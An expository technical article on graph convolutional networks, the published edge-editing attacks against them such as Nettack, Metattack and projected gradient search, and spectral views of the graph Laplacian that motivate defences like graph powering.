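# Edge Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks and Spectral Defences Based on Robust Graph Operators

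## Graph convolutional networks and attacks on their edges

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that labels the nodes of a graph by mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the design and tested it mainly on networks of scientific papers, where the task is to predict each paper's subject from its words and citations. The citations provide much of the information about a paper's subject, so anyone who can add a few false ones or delete a few real ones can change the network's predictions. An attack that changes edges but not node features is called a topological attack. One family of defences replaces the matrix used for mixing with another, built from the same edges, that should change less when a few edges are edited. Graph powering, which links nodes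 a few steps apart as well as direct neighbours, is one such defence.

### The matrices of a graph

A graph consists of a set of n nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Kipf and Welling ignore the direction of the citation, as does most work on attacks.

The adjacency matrix A is an n × n table with a 1 in row i, column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. A node's degree is the number of its edges, and the degree matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each node also has a row of features (for a paper, which words occur in it), and these rows form the feature matrix X.

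An eigenvector of a matrix M is a non-zero vector u that M multiplies by a number λ, called the eigenvalue, so that Mu = λu. A symmetric n × n matrix has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Any list of n numbers, one per node, can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of these eigenvectors, so the matrix's effect on them determines its effect on every such list.

The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. Its use becomes clear when it acts on a list x of one number per node:

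xᵀLx = the sum, over all edges (i, j), of (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

The result is small when neighbours have similar values and large when they differ. For example, the Laplacian of three papers linked in a chain has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. The eigenvector for 0 gives all three papers the same value, so nothing changes across an edge. The eigenvector for 1 is (1, 0, −1), which changes steadily from one end to the other. The eigenvector for 3 is (1, −2, 1), which changes sign across each edge. Larger graphs behave the same way. By analogy with sound, eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are called low frequencies, and those with large eigenvalues are called high frequencies.

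Most networks use a normalised Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix. The normalisation divides each entry of A by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. This keeps every eigenvalue between 0 and 2, however large the graph (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*).

### The GCN layer

A GCN consists of a few layers of the form

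H′ = σ(ÂHW)

H has one row per node. In the first layer it is the feature matrix X, and in later layers it is the previous layer's output. W is a matrix of learned weights, the same for every node. σ is a non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. H′ is the layer's output, again with one row per node.

Â is the graph operator, the only place where the edges come in. To build it, Kipf and Welling first give every node an edge to itself, a self-loop, so that A becomes Ã = A + I and each degree dᵢ becomes d̃ᵢ = dᵢ + 1. They then normalise:

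Âᵢⱼ = Ãᵢⱼ / √(d̃ᵢ d̃ⱼ)

Multiplying H by Â replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, giving less weight to neighbours with many edges. Without the self-loop, a node's own features would drop out of the sum.

The standard model has two layers, and its output is Z = softmax(Â ReLU(ÂXW₀) W₁), where the softmax turns each node's final row into class probabilities. Each layer performs one round of mixing, so a paper's predicted label depends on papers up to two steps away. An attacker who adds an edge between i and j puts two new entries into Â and, by raising both nodes' degrees, lowers the other entries in those two rows and columns. Through the same mixing, this can change the prediction for any node within two steps of i or j.

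### Low and high frequencies

The spectrum of a matrix is its set of eigenvalues, and GCNs count as spectral methods because Kipf and Welling derived the layer from a spectral filter. Such a filter splits a signal (one number per node) into components along the Laplacian's eigenvectors, multiplies each component by a number g(λ) that depends only on its eigenvalue λ, and adds the components up again. Finding all the eigenvectors takes time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so earlier work had used a polynomial for g. The filter is then a polynomial in the Laplacian and can be applied without finding eigenvectors. If the polynomial has degree K, the output at each node depends only on nodes up to K steps away.

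Kipf and Welling reduced the polynomial to degree 1 and tied its two coefficients together, which left the operator I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). Its eigenvalues range from 0 to 2, so values can explode or vanish when layers are stacked. They fixed this by moving the self-loop inside the normalisation, which gives Â. These simplifications did not reduce accuracy on their benchmarks. On Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers, the network with Â reached 81.5% accuracy, against 79.5% with a polynomial of degree 3. On the larger Pubmed graph, it reached 79.0%, against 74.4%.

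Â acts as a low-pass filter. It equals the identity minus the normalised Laplacian of the graph with self-loops, so Â and this Laplacian share their eigenvectors, and Â multiplies a component of frequency λ by 1 − λ. Slowly varying components pass almost unchanged, and components with λ near 1 almost vanish. In the example of three papers in a row, Â multiplies the three components by 1, 1/2 and −1/6, so the jagged one loses five sixths of its size in a single layer.

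Without the self-loops, the three multipliers become 1, 0 and −1, so the jagged component keeps its full size and its sign flips. Three papers in a row are an extreme case, since a normalised Laplacian has the eigenvalue 2 only if some connected part of the graph splits into two groups with edges only between them. But the effect is general. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) showed that self-loops shrink the largest eigenvalue, and NT and Maehara (2019), in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, proved that they shrink every nonzero eigenvalue.

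NT and Maehara also tested whether the low frequencies are the useful ones. They split the features of three citation graphs into frequencies, rebuilt them from only the lowest k, and trained an ordinary two-layer network on the result, without access to the edges. Accuracy tended to peak within the lowest 20% of the spectrum. On Cora, adding the high frequencies only reduced accuracy. They concluded that the features already hold most of the information and that the graph mainly removes noise from them.

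In *Position*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the spectral explanation of GCNs. They point out that the frequencies of classical signal processing depend on shifting a signal along a line or a grid, and a general graph has no such shift. They argue that the low-pass behaviour comes from averaging over neighbours and that the Fourier language adds nothing. They may well be right about why GCNs work, but Â still multiplies each of its eigenvectors by the matching eigenvalue. An attacker who changes the edges changes those eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and a spectral defence can start from that fact alone.

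### The task and the three graphs

The task throughout is semi-supervised node classification. Every node belongs to a class, and the network learns from the labels of a small subset of nodes to predict the rest. In the usual setting, called transductive, the whole graph is available during training, including the test nodes and their edges, but not the test nodes' labels.

Three citation graphs are the common test bed. On each, Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class, tuned on another 500 papers and tested on 1,000. The last two columns below give the accuracy they reported for the GCN and for a comparable network that ignores the edges.

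| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Training labels | GCN | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 140 | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 120 | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 60 | 79.0% | 71.4% |

Using the edges raises accuracy by about 26 points on Cora and 24 on Citeseer, but by fewer than 8 on Pubmed. These graphs are also sparse. The average paper has about four edges in Cora and fewer than three in Citeseer, so a single false citation can make up a large share of the information the network has about a paper.

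Bahi reports that researchers now consider these graphs too small to distinguish good models from mediocre ones, because a carefully tuned simple model can match an elaborate one. Accuracy also depends on which papers are labelled. When Kipf and Welling drew the split at random instead of using the standard one, accuracy on Citeseer fell from 70.3% to 67.9%, so a gain of a point or two on one split is weak evidence that a defence is better.

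### What an attacker may do

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) was the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. It considered changes to both features and edges, and found that a few changes could sharply reduce accuracy. Feature attacks are still studied separately. For instance, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive one from the leading eigenvector of Â, which has eigenvalue 1 and entries proportional to the square root of each node's degree, including its self-loop. Most defences, however, address changes to the edges.

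In an evasion attack, the network trains on the clean graph and the attacker changes edges once the network is in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes edges before training, so the network learns from a corrupted graph. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) observe in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that evasion is easier for the attacker because the model is fixed, but that poisoning is the more natural threat in the transductive setting, where the network is trained and tested on the same graph.

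An attack can aim to make the network misclassify one chosen node (a targeted or local attack) or to lower accuracy over the whole test set (a global attack). Results for the two are hard to compare, since a network can stay accurate on average under attack while individual nodes remain easy to attack successfully.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the graph, the labels and the trained weights. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and trains a substitute model to develop the attack. A black-box attacker has neither the labels nor the weights. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, call the white-box assumption strong and often unrealistic, and work mostly with the grey-box one. Mujkanovic and colleagues prefer white-box attacks because they want to know how much a defence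 can withstand, and a weak attack makes any defence look good. Both choices are reasonable, but a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which assumption was used.

Finally, the attacker has a budget Δ, the maximum number of edges it may add or delete. Without a limit, it could replace the whole graph. Some papers set a fixed number, and others a percentage of all edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues compare defences at 5% of all edges for global evasion and 2.5% for global poisoning, and for a single target they allow as many changes as the node has edges. *AuditVotes* (2025) limits additions and deletions separately. The same percentage can allow different numbers of changes, because edge counts for the same dataset vary between papers. A 10% budget on Citeseer is 473 edges by Kipf and Welling's count, but 367 by the count of Ngo and colleagues, who list 3,668 edges for a graph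 with the same number of nodes.

With these choices made, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Write A′ for the altered adjacency matrix, f for the network with weights θ, y for the true labels, and ℓ for a loss that grows as the predictions get worse:

maximise ℓ(f_θ(A′, X), y) over all A′ with ‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ

‖A′ − A‖₀ counts the entries in which the two matrices differ. The limit is 2Δ because each undirected edge fills two entries. In an evasion attack, θ is trained on the clean graph and then held fixed. In a poisoning attack, θ is trained on A′, so in principle the model must be retrained for every candidate graph.

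Nobody solves this problem exactly, because there are too many combinations of edges to check. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, each of which the attacker could join or separate, so a budget of just two edges allows some 6.7 trillion combinations. Practical attacks use heuristics, many of them guided by the gradient of the loss. The damage they find is therefore a lower bound on the damage possible with the same budget.

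Even so, the damage is considerable. Ngo and colleagues changed one edge per target and measured how often a plain GCN then misclassified the target. Excluding a deliberately naive baseline, their evasion attacks succeeded on 26–32% of targets on Cora, 23–35% on Citeseer and 30–36% on Pubmed. With five edges, the success rate reached about 70% on Cora and Citeseer. The 50 targets in each experiment were not a random sample. They included ten correctly classified nodes on which the network had the lowest confidence, and another ten with the fewest edges. Nodes with few edges were much more vulnerable than nodes with many, as the form of Â would suggest. If a paper with one neighbour gains a second, the new neighbour supplies roughly a third of the sum, compared with about a twentieth for a paper with twenty neighbours.

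On Pubmed, edges add little to accuracy, yet one false edge does as much harm as on the other two graphs. This suggests that false edges can badly damage a network's accuracy even when its real edges contribute little to it, but the comparison is loose because Ngo and colleagues trained on more labels than Kipf and Welling did.

Replacing Â with the identity matrix defeats every topological attack, because the network then ignores the edges. Its accuracy on Cora is 55.1%, as shown in the "no edges" column of the table. A useful replacement for Â has to keep most of the accuracy that the edges add while giving the attacker's few edits little influence. In *Power up!*, the paper that proposed graph powering for GCNs, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) object that earlier defences, which mostly added or dropped edges during training, had never reported their effect on clean data, and they suspect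 that it was harmful. They blame the Laplacian itself and set out to replace it, mainly to defend against evasion attacks.

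## Choosing which edges to change: how attacks are built

Changing edges at random does a GCN little harm. An attacker on Cora therefore has to find a few damaging pairs of nodes among 3.7 million, and the published attacks differ mainly in how they search for them. A small network, worked out by hand, shows what makes one pair more damaging than another.

### One edge in a one-layer network

Take a single linear layer with no learned weights and one feature per node. The score of node v is its entry in Âx, and the sign of the score decides the label. Node v has feature 0.1 and one neighbour, which has feature 1 and degree 5. All degrees in this example include the self-loop, so v has degree 2 and its score is

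0.1/2 + 1/√(2 × 5) = 0.050 + 0.316 = 0.366

The attacker now joins v to a previously isolated node with feature −1. This raises v's degree to 3 and the new neighbour's degree to 2, so the score becomes

0.1/3 + 1/√(3 × 5) − 1/√(3 × 2) = 0.033 + 0.258 − 0.408 = −0.117

and the label flips. Suppose instead that the node with feature −1 already had nine neighbours. Its degree rises from 10 to 11, its contribution shrinks to −1/√(3 × 11) = −0.174, and v keeps its label with a score of 0.117. Because of the normalisation, a well-connected false neighbour counts for less. In this example, the label flips only if the false neighbour had at most one edge before the attack.

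The target's own degree matters too. If v had ten neighbours like its first one, its score would be 1.36. One edge to an isolated node would lower that only to 1.10, and the attacker would need seven such edges to flip the label.

Deleting an edge works less well here than adding one. If the attacker removes v's only real edge, v falls back on its own feature and scores 0.1, which is still positive. A deletion can only take away evidence for the right label, while an addition brings in evidence for the wrong one. (With two layers, a new neighbour also brings in the features of its own neighbours, so its degree is no longer the whole story.)

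### DICE: random edits guided by labels

DICE stands for "disconnect internally, connect externally". *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016) proposed it as a way for a group of people to hide from community-detection software. With a budget of b changes, the members cut some links among themselves and use the rest to link to outsiders. They need no technical knowledge or map of the whole network. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, for instance in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026).

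In attacks on node classification, classes take the place of communities. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, tested a version of DICE that randomly chooses, for each change, whether to delete an edge within a class or add one between two classes. DICE optimises no objective and takes almost no computation, but it needs labels. Zügner and Günnemann gave it all the true labels, including those of the test nodes.

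DICE did little damage on Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges that is similar to Cora. With a budget of 10% of all edges, it raised the error rate of a GCN trained on the altered graph from 16.6% to 19.5%. This makes DICE a useful control, since an attack that searches for damaging edge changes should do much better with the same budget.

### Nettack: greedy search on a simplified network

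*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* introduced Nettack, which attacks one node at a time. Trying every candidate edge on the real network would be slow, so the attacker works on a substitute, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix W, and the class scores are simply Â²XW. The attacker trains W once on the clean graph and keeps it fixed. For a target v whose current class is c₀, the objective is to make this gap as large as possible:

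(highest score of v for any class other than c₀) − (score of v for c₀)

Once the gap is positive, the simplified network misclassifies v. The attacker searches greedily. At each step it computes the gap each allowed change would produce, makes the one that gives the largest gap, and repeats this on the altered graph until the budget runs out. Nettack can edit features in the same way, although edge changes affect the gap more.

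Adding one edge changes only a few entries of Â², and the paper derives a formula that updates each of them in constant time. In a direct attack, where every changed edge touches the target, each step therefore takes time roughly proportional to the number of nodes times the size of the target's two-step neighbourhood. The attacker also uses a statistical test to reject any change that would noticeably shift the graph's degree distribution.

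Computing the exact effect of each edge is more reliable than following the gradient, because a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, and an edge is either present or absent. In the paper's comparison of the two, the gradient often predicted the effect of a whole edge poorly, and sometimes it had the wrong sign.

With a budget of d + 2 changes, where d is the target's degree, Nettack cut the share of correctly classified targets on Cora-ML from 90% to 1%, even though the GCN was retrained on the altered graph. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes left 61% of targets correctly classified. When the attacker could not edit the target itself, but only the edges and features of five of its neighbours, 67% were still classified correctly.

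That budget is generous, since it lets the attacker add three false edges to a node with one real edge. It also grows with the target's degree, which hides much of the protection that a high degree gives. Only 0.3% of the targets with one to five edges were still classified correctly, compared with 5% of those with more than 100.

Nettack is poorly suited to global attacks. Zügner and Günnemann adapted it by attacking randomly chosen nodes one after another. With 5% of edges changed, the error rate on Citeseer rose from 28.5% to 31.9%, but the run on Cora-ML had not finished after three days.

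### Projected gradient attack: fractional edges

A greedy search never revises an earlier choice. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this by letting an edge be partly present while the search runs. Each pair of nodes gets a number s between 0 and 1. A value of 0 leaves the pair as it is, and a value of 1 flips it, adding the edge if it is absent and deleting it if it is present. A value of 0.3 gives an unlinked pair an edge of weight 0.3, or lowers an existing edge to 0.7. With the network's weights fixed, the problem becomes

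minimise the sum of fᵢ(s) over all nodes i, subject to Σs ≤ Δ and 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

Here fᵢ is low when the network misclassifies node i. Xu and colleagues try two versions of fᵢ, the negative cross-entropy loss and the margin by which the probability of the true class exceeds that of the most likely wrong class.

Each round has two steps. The first moves s a little way along the gradient, in the direction that hurts the network most. This can exceed the budget, so the second step projects s onto the nearest allowed point. It subtracts the same number μ from every entry and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, choosing μ so that the entries add up to Δ. For example, if three pairs have the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and the budget is one edge, then μ is 0.2 and the new values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

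After 200 rounds, the attacker treats each pair's value s as the probability of flipping that pair. It then draws 20 random sets of edits using these probabilities and keeps the most damaging set that fits the budget.

With a budget of 5% of edges, this raised the error rate of a fixed GCN on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, while a greedy attack on the same network reached 25.2%. Mujkanovic and colleagues also describe greedy attacks as relatively weak, although a single greedy run conveniently gives the attack for every smaller budget too.

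The projected gradient attack stores a number and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. It also optimises fractional edges, which must be converted to whole edges for the final attack, and this conversion can make the attack less damaging.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, address the related problem of misleading gradients. They give the example of the ReLU function, which rises by 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, even though its gradient at 0 is computed as 0. They therefore average the gradients at several points between "no edge" and "edge" and rank the possible edits by the result.

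### Metattack: differentiating through training

In a poisoning attack, the network's weights depend on the graph that the attacker is editing. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann introduced, takes this into account by treating the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure, much like a learning rate. Training is a chain of small weight updates, each of which depends smoothly on the entries of A once they are allowed to be fractional. The attacker can therefore differentiate the final loss all the way back through the chain:

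change in loss per unit change in A = (direct effect through Â) + (effect through the trained weights θ)

The sum is called the meta-gradient. A positive entry for an unlinked pair means that adding an edge would raise the loss after training, and a negative entry for a linked pair means that deleting the edge would raise it. Metattack makes the edit predicted to raise the loss most, retrains Nettack's simplified network for 100 steps, recomputes the meta-gradient, and repeats until the edit budget is used up.

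The attacker wants to raise the loss on the test nodes but does not have their labels. Meta-Train instead raises the loss on the labelled training nodes, assuming that a network that cannot fit its training data will also do badly on other nodes. Meta-Self first trains a network on the clean graph, then treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as true labels and raises the loss on those nodes. Using predicted labels does not seem to weaken the attack much. When Zügner and Günnemann supplied the true test labels instead, the attack at 5% of edges was about as strong as with predicted labels on Citeseer and weaker on Cora-ML.

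Each edit takes time proportional to T × N², where T is the number of training steps and N the number of nodes. The attacker must also keep the weights from every training step in memory. Zügner and Günnemann put the practical limit for an ordinary graphics card at about 20,000 nodes, roughly the size of Pubmed. They also offer less demanding approximations. With 5% of edges changed, one of these raised the error rate on Pubmed from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE.

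The table gives the error rates of a GCN when the attacker may change 5% of the edges. The poisoning results come from Zügner and Günnemann, who labelled 10% of the nodes. The evasion results come from Xu and colleagues, who used 140 labels on Cora and 120 on Citeseer. Their greedy attack is a version of Meta-Self that keeps the weights fixed.

| Attack | Poisoning, Cora-ML | Poisoning, Citeseer | Evasion, Cora | Evasion, Citeseer |
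|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy, fixed weights | – | – | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| Projected gradient (cross-entropy) | – | – | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Meta-Train | 22.0% | 30.3% | – | – |
| Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.7% | 31.2% |

On Citeseer, Meta-Self made the GCN worse than a simple classifier that ignores the edges. The damage depends strongly on the budget. On Cora-ML, changing 1% of edges with Meta-Self barely moved the error rate (17.0%), while changing 10% raised it to 34.5%, or 37.3% with Meta-Train.

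Most of the harm comes through the weights the network learns from the altered graph. When Zügner and Günnemann dropped the second term of the meta-gradient, so that the attack ignored how training responds to the graph, the error rate on Cora-ML was only 17.2% with 5% of edges changed. In another test, they altered 25% of the edges. A network trained on the clean graph was almost as accurate on the poisoned graph (83%) as on the clean one (85%), while a network trained on the poisoned graph reached only 52% accuracy on the clean graph.

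A graph made by Metattack is a demanding test of a defence if the network trains on it, but a weaker one if the network has already trained on clean data. The evasion columns of the table support this, since Meta-Self is much less effective there than the projected gradient attack. Graph powering mainly defends against evasion, so resistance to Metattack's graphs in that setting would be weak evidence that it works.

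Xu and colleagues also built a poisoning attack, which alternates between updating the edges and updating the weights. It did about as well as Meta-Self against their own retrained model, but they warn that the retrained weights may be poor for reasons other than the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that this alternating scheme is weaker than computing an evasion attack and training on the altered graph. Their stronger poisoning attack, Meta-PGD, uses Metattack's meta-gradient in a projected gradient search instead of a greedy one. They found that it often beats Metattack.

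### Larger graphs and wasted budget

A graph with 2.5 million nodes has about three trillion pairs of nodes, far too many to store. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) avoid storing them all by considering only a small random block of pairs at a time. Their method, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), is a version of the projected gradient attack. In each round it updates the values of the pairs in the current block, projects those values onto the budget, keeps the pairs with high values, and replaces the rest with newly drawn pairs. After a number of rounds it stops drawing new pairs and refines the ones it has.

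Besides the memory for the network itself, the block-wise method needs memory that grows with the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes. A conventional attack on Pubmed takes about 20 gigabytes. Geisler and colleagues used the block-wise method to attack whole graphs of up to 2.5 million nodes, and a related method for a more scalable network to attack single nodes in a graph of 111 million. On graphs of this size, most pairs never enter a block, but the attack only needs enough good edges, even if they are not the best possible ones. On small graphs, it did about as much damage as the version that considers every pair.

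They also found that earlier global attacks had been wasting much of their budget. Cross-entropy keeps rising as a node's prediction gets worse, so an attacker who maximises it goes on spending edges on nodes that the network already gets wrong. The margin loss has a different fault, because it gives no preference to nodes that are close to flipping. Geisler and colleagues propose

tanh(highest score for a wrong class − score for the true class)

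The hyperbolic tangent is steep near zero and flat far from it, so the attack concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary rather than those already clearly misclassified. Better losses can reportedly double an attack's strength on common datasets. A defence that looked robust against a cross-entropy attack may therefore have faced an attack only half as strong as those available.

*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses the block-wise search to apply Meta-PGD to larger graphs. Mafi and colleagues list several newer attacks, including GraD (2023), which scores edges by gradients, and VoteAttack (2024) and GOttack (2025), which use the graph's structure to help choose edges. Other attacks target the eigenvalues of the Laplacian instead of the network's loss.

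Newer attacks are not always stronger. Nettack, published in 2018, is still a serious test for single targets. In a 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, its average rank was 1.47 in one comparison and 1.87 in another, where 1 would mean the most damaging attack in every setting. For global attacks, the choice of loss and search method matters more, and the stronger options date from 2021 and later.

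### Why attacks mostly add edges

The attacks differ in method but tend to make similar edits. On Cora-ML, 81% of Meta-Self's changes added an edge, and most of these joined nodes from different classes:

| Change by Meta-Self | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edge deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

Wu and colleagues saw the same preference in every attack they examined, including Nettack. They measured the similarity of two papers by the Jaccard index, which is the number of words that both papers contain divided by the number that at least one contains. After an attack, the targets had many more neighbours with low similarity. In one case, Nettack attacked a paper with three edges, deleting the edge to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and adding edges to two papers that shared no words with the target.

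The one-layer example suggests why. Deleting edges leaves a node with less evidence, while adding edges gives it contrary evidence. An attacker also has far more edges to add than to delete, since only a tiny fraction of node pairs in a sparse graph are linked.

Given this pattern, an easy defence is to remove edges between dissimilar nodes before using the graph. Wu and colleagues proposed such a filter, and it works against attacks that don't account for it. But Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the filter can restrict the search to edges that pass it.

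The pattern also does not fully explain the damage, since DICE adds edges between classes with perfect knowledge of the labels and does little harm. Zügner and Günnemann compared the edges Metattack adds with the original ones by the distance between their endpoints before the edit, the endpoints' degrees, and the number of shortest paths through the edge. They found that Metattack has only a slight tendency to join distant nodes and nodes with few edges, and left open what makes its edges so harmful. There is a clue for Nettack, whose edits tend to affect the high frequencies of the adjacency matrix disproportionately. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, this observation motivated a spectral defence that keeps only the matrix's leading components.

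### What a real attacker can edit

The attacks above mostly assume that the attacker can join or separate any two nodes. Few real attackers can. The author of a scientific paper can add references to it but cannot delete references from other people's papers. (Since a GCN usually ignores the direction of a citation, citing a stranger's paper does change that paper's neighbourhood.)

*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) studies software that represents the computers on a network as nodes and the traffic between them as edges, and labels each edge as harmless or malicious. The attacker has taken over a computer inside the network and wants its malicious traffic to go unnoticed. It cannot edit the graph directly, see the detector's output or obtain its training data. It can only add edges, by sending more traffic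 from the compromised computer, or add nodes, by bringing new machines into contact with the network.

Crude versions of this were enough, with the attacker picking the other end of each connection at random and using no gradient or substitute network. Harmless-looking connections did the most damage in almost all cases. The detector caught all of the Menti botnet's malicious traffic on the clean graph, but on average only 2.7% once the attacker added between one and 20 such connections. Menti was an extreme case, and the one in which adversarial training helped most. Other types of malicious traffic were harder to hide.

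Extra malicious connections were less reliable, because many of them together form a pattern that the detector recognises. New nodes made a difference only when the attacker added more than 100.

This detector is not a GCN, and it labels edges instead of nodes, so the figures do not carry over to citation graphs. But the study supports the narrower conclusion that attackers can realistically add edges from nodes they control, and that this can work without any of the knowledge that Nettack or Metattack requires. Deleting other people's edges, or adding an edge between two strangers' nodes, is much less realistic.

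Adding edges does more damage than removing them. Attackers who can only change edges at their own nodes are less effective against somebody else's node, as Nettack's weaker results show when it changes only the edges of the target's neighbours. This restriction hardly matters to a fraudster who wants to hide their own account.

### Edits that change the right answer

In research on images, an attack counts as successful only if a person would still give the altered picture its original label. Nobody can check a graph by eye, so most work on graphs instead keeps the attacker's budget small and assumes that the true labels stay the same. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) question this assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. Most nodes in real graphs have few edges, so even an attacker with a small budget can replace a node's entire neighbourhood. Checking the degree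 distribution does not help much, because swapping the endpoints of random pairs of edges can rewire a graph completely without changing any node's degree.

To test the assumption, they need graphs for which the right answer is known. They use a contextual stochastic block model, a recipe for random graphs with two hidden classes. Each node draws a class by a fair coin toss and then draws features from a bell curve centred on that class. Two nodes are linked with probability p if they share a class and with probability q if they do not. Given this recipe, one can compute the most likely class of a node from its features and edges, both before and after an attack. Gosch and colleagues use the best possible classifier, g, as the reference and compare a network f with it. Both must agree on the clean graph. There are then two ways in which f can fail:

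- If g keeps its answer after the edit and f changes its own, the edit is a true adversarial example.
- If g changes its answer and f does not, f is "over-robust": it ignores evidence that should have changed its mind.

For most nodes, the usual budgets allowed many edits that changed the most likely class. All the graph networks tested were over-robust, and over-robustness accounted for a considerable part of what a conventional test would count as robustness. Similar patterns appeared on real graphs, although the right answer is not known exactly for those graphs.

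Nettack's budget is large enough for this to matter because it lets false neighbours outnumber real ones. In the one-layer example, node v ends up with one real neighbour and one false one, so a careful observer who saw only that graph would also be unsure of v's label.

But the most likely label is not always the true one. A false citation does not change what a paper is about, and a compromised computer is still compromised after it sends some harmless traffic. A wrong prediction harms the victim just as much whether or not the evidence supported it. The work of Gosch and colleagues is therefore less useful for judging how much harm an attack does than for judging how much a defence can be expected to prevent. If the wrong class is the most likely one given the altered graph, no method that relies on that graph alone can be expected to recover the right one.

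Robustness alone can be a misleading measure of a defence. A network that always gives the same answer has no adversarial examples, and any defence that makes a network less sensitive to edges will gain some robustness for the same reason. This loss of sensitivity is not inevitable, since Gosch and colleagues prove that a classifier can in principle have the best possible accuracy and robustness together for a node newly added to a graph. In their experiments, letting the networks also use the known labels of training nodes reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy on clean graphs.

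## Checking the Laplacian: what hubs and edited edges do to its spectrum

*Power up!* criticises the Laplacian on two grounds. First, in a sparse graph, the leading eigenvectors often miss the communities even when nobody has tampered with the edges. These are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix or its normalised form, which correspond to the lowest frequencies of the Laplacian. Second, an attacker who edits edges can shift the eigenvalues and eigenvectors further. A new operator could fix one problem without fixing the other, so each needs its own evidence.

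### Communities in the second eigenvector

The stochastic block model (SBM) generates graphs with known communities, which makes it possible to check whether eigenvectors reveal them. It divides n nodes evenly and at random into k communities, then links each pair of nodes with probability a/n if they share a community and b/n if they do not, where a is larger than b. Unlike the version Gosch and colleagues used, it gives the nodes no features, so the edges are the only evidence of the communities.

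For two equal communities, the expected adjacency matrix replaces each entry of A with the probability that it is 1. Apart from the diagonal, which makes little difference, each row has n/2 entries equal to a/n and n/2 equal to b/n. Multiplying this matrix by the vector of ones gives (a + b)/2 in every position, so the vector of ones is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is the average degree.

The vector σ has 1 for every node in the first community and −1 for every node in the second. Multiplying it by the matrix gives (a − b)/2 for nodes in the first community and −(a − b)/2 for nodes in the second, so σ is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue (a − b)/2. This eigenvalue is the average number of neighbours a node has inside its community minus the average number outside. All the other eigenvalues are zero. The signs of the second eigenvector, σ, give the communities exactly.

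An actual graph drawn from the model departs from this average, which adds many smaller eigenvalues. The communities remain visible in the spectrum if the second eigenvalue is clearly larger than these, a property that Jin and colleagues call spectral separation. Their benchmark is a random graph without communities in which every node has exactly r neighbours. All its eigenvalues after the first stay below about 2√(r − 1), which is 6 for ten neighbours. If nine of the ten are inside the node's community and one is outside, the community eigenvalue is 8, well above that level.

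### How a hub hides the communities

Citation graphs are much sparser than that, and their degrees are uneven. A node, its d neighbours and the edges joining it to them form a star, with the node as its hub. If the hub has the value 1 and each neighbour has the value 1/√d, multiplying by the adjacency matrix replaces the hub's value with the sum of its neighbours' values, which is d × 1/√d = √d. It also replaces each neighbour's value with the hub's value, 1, which equals √d × 1/√d. Every value is multiplied by √d, so √d is an eigenvalue of the star.

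A graph with a node of degree d has an eigenvalue of at least √d, whatever other edges it has. The largest eigenvalue of A is the maximum of xᵀAx / xᵀx over all nonzero vectors x. The star's vector gives √d, and further edges among these nodes can only increase this value because none of the vector's entries is negative.

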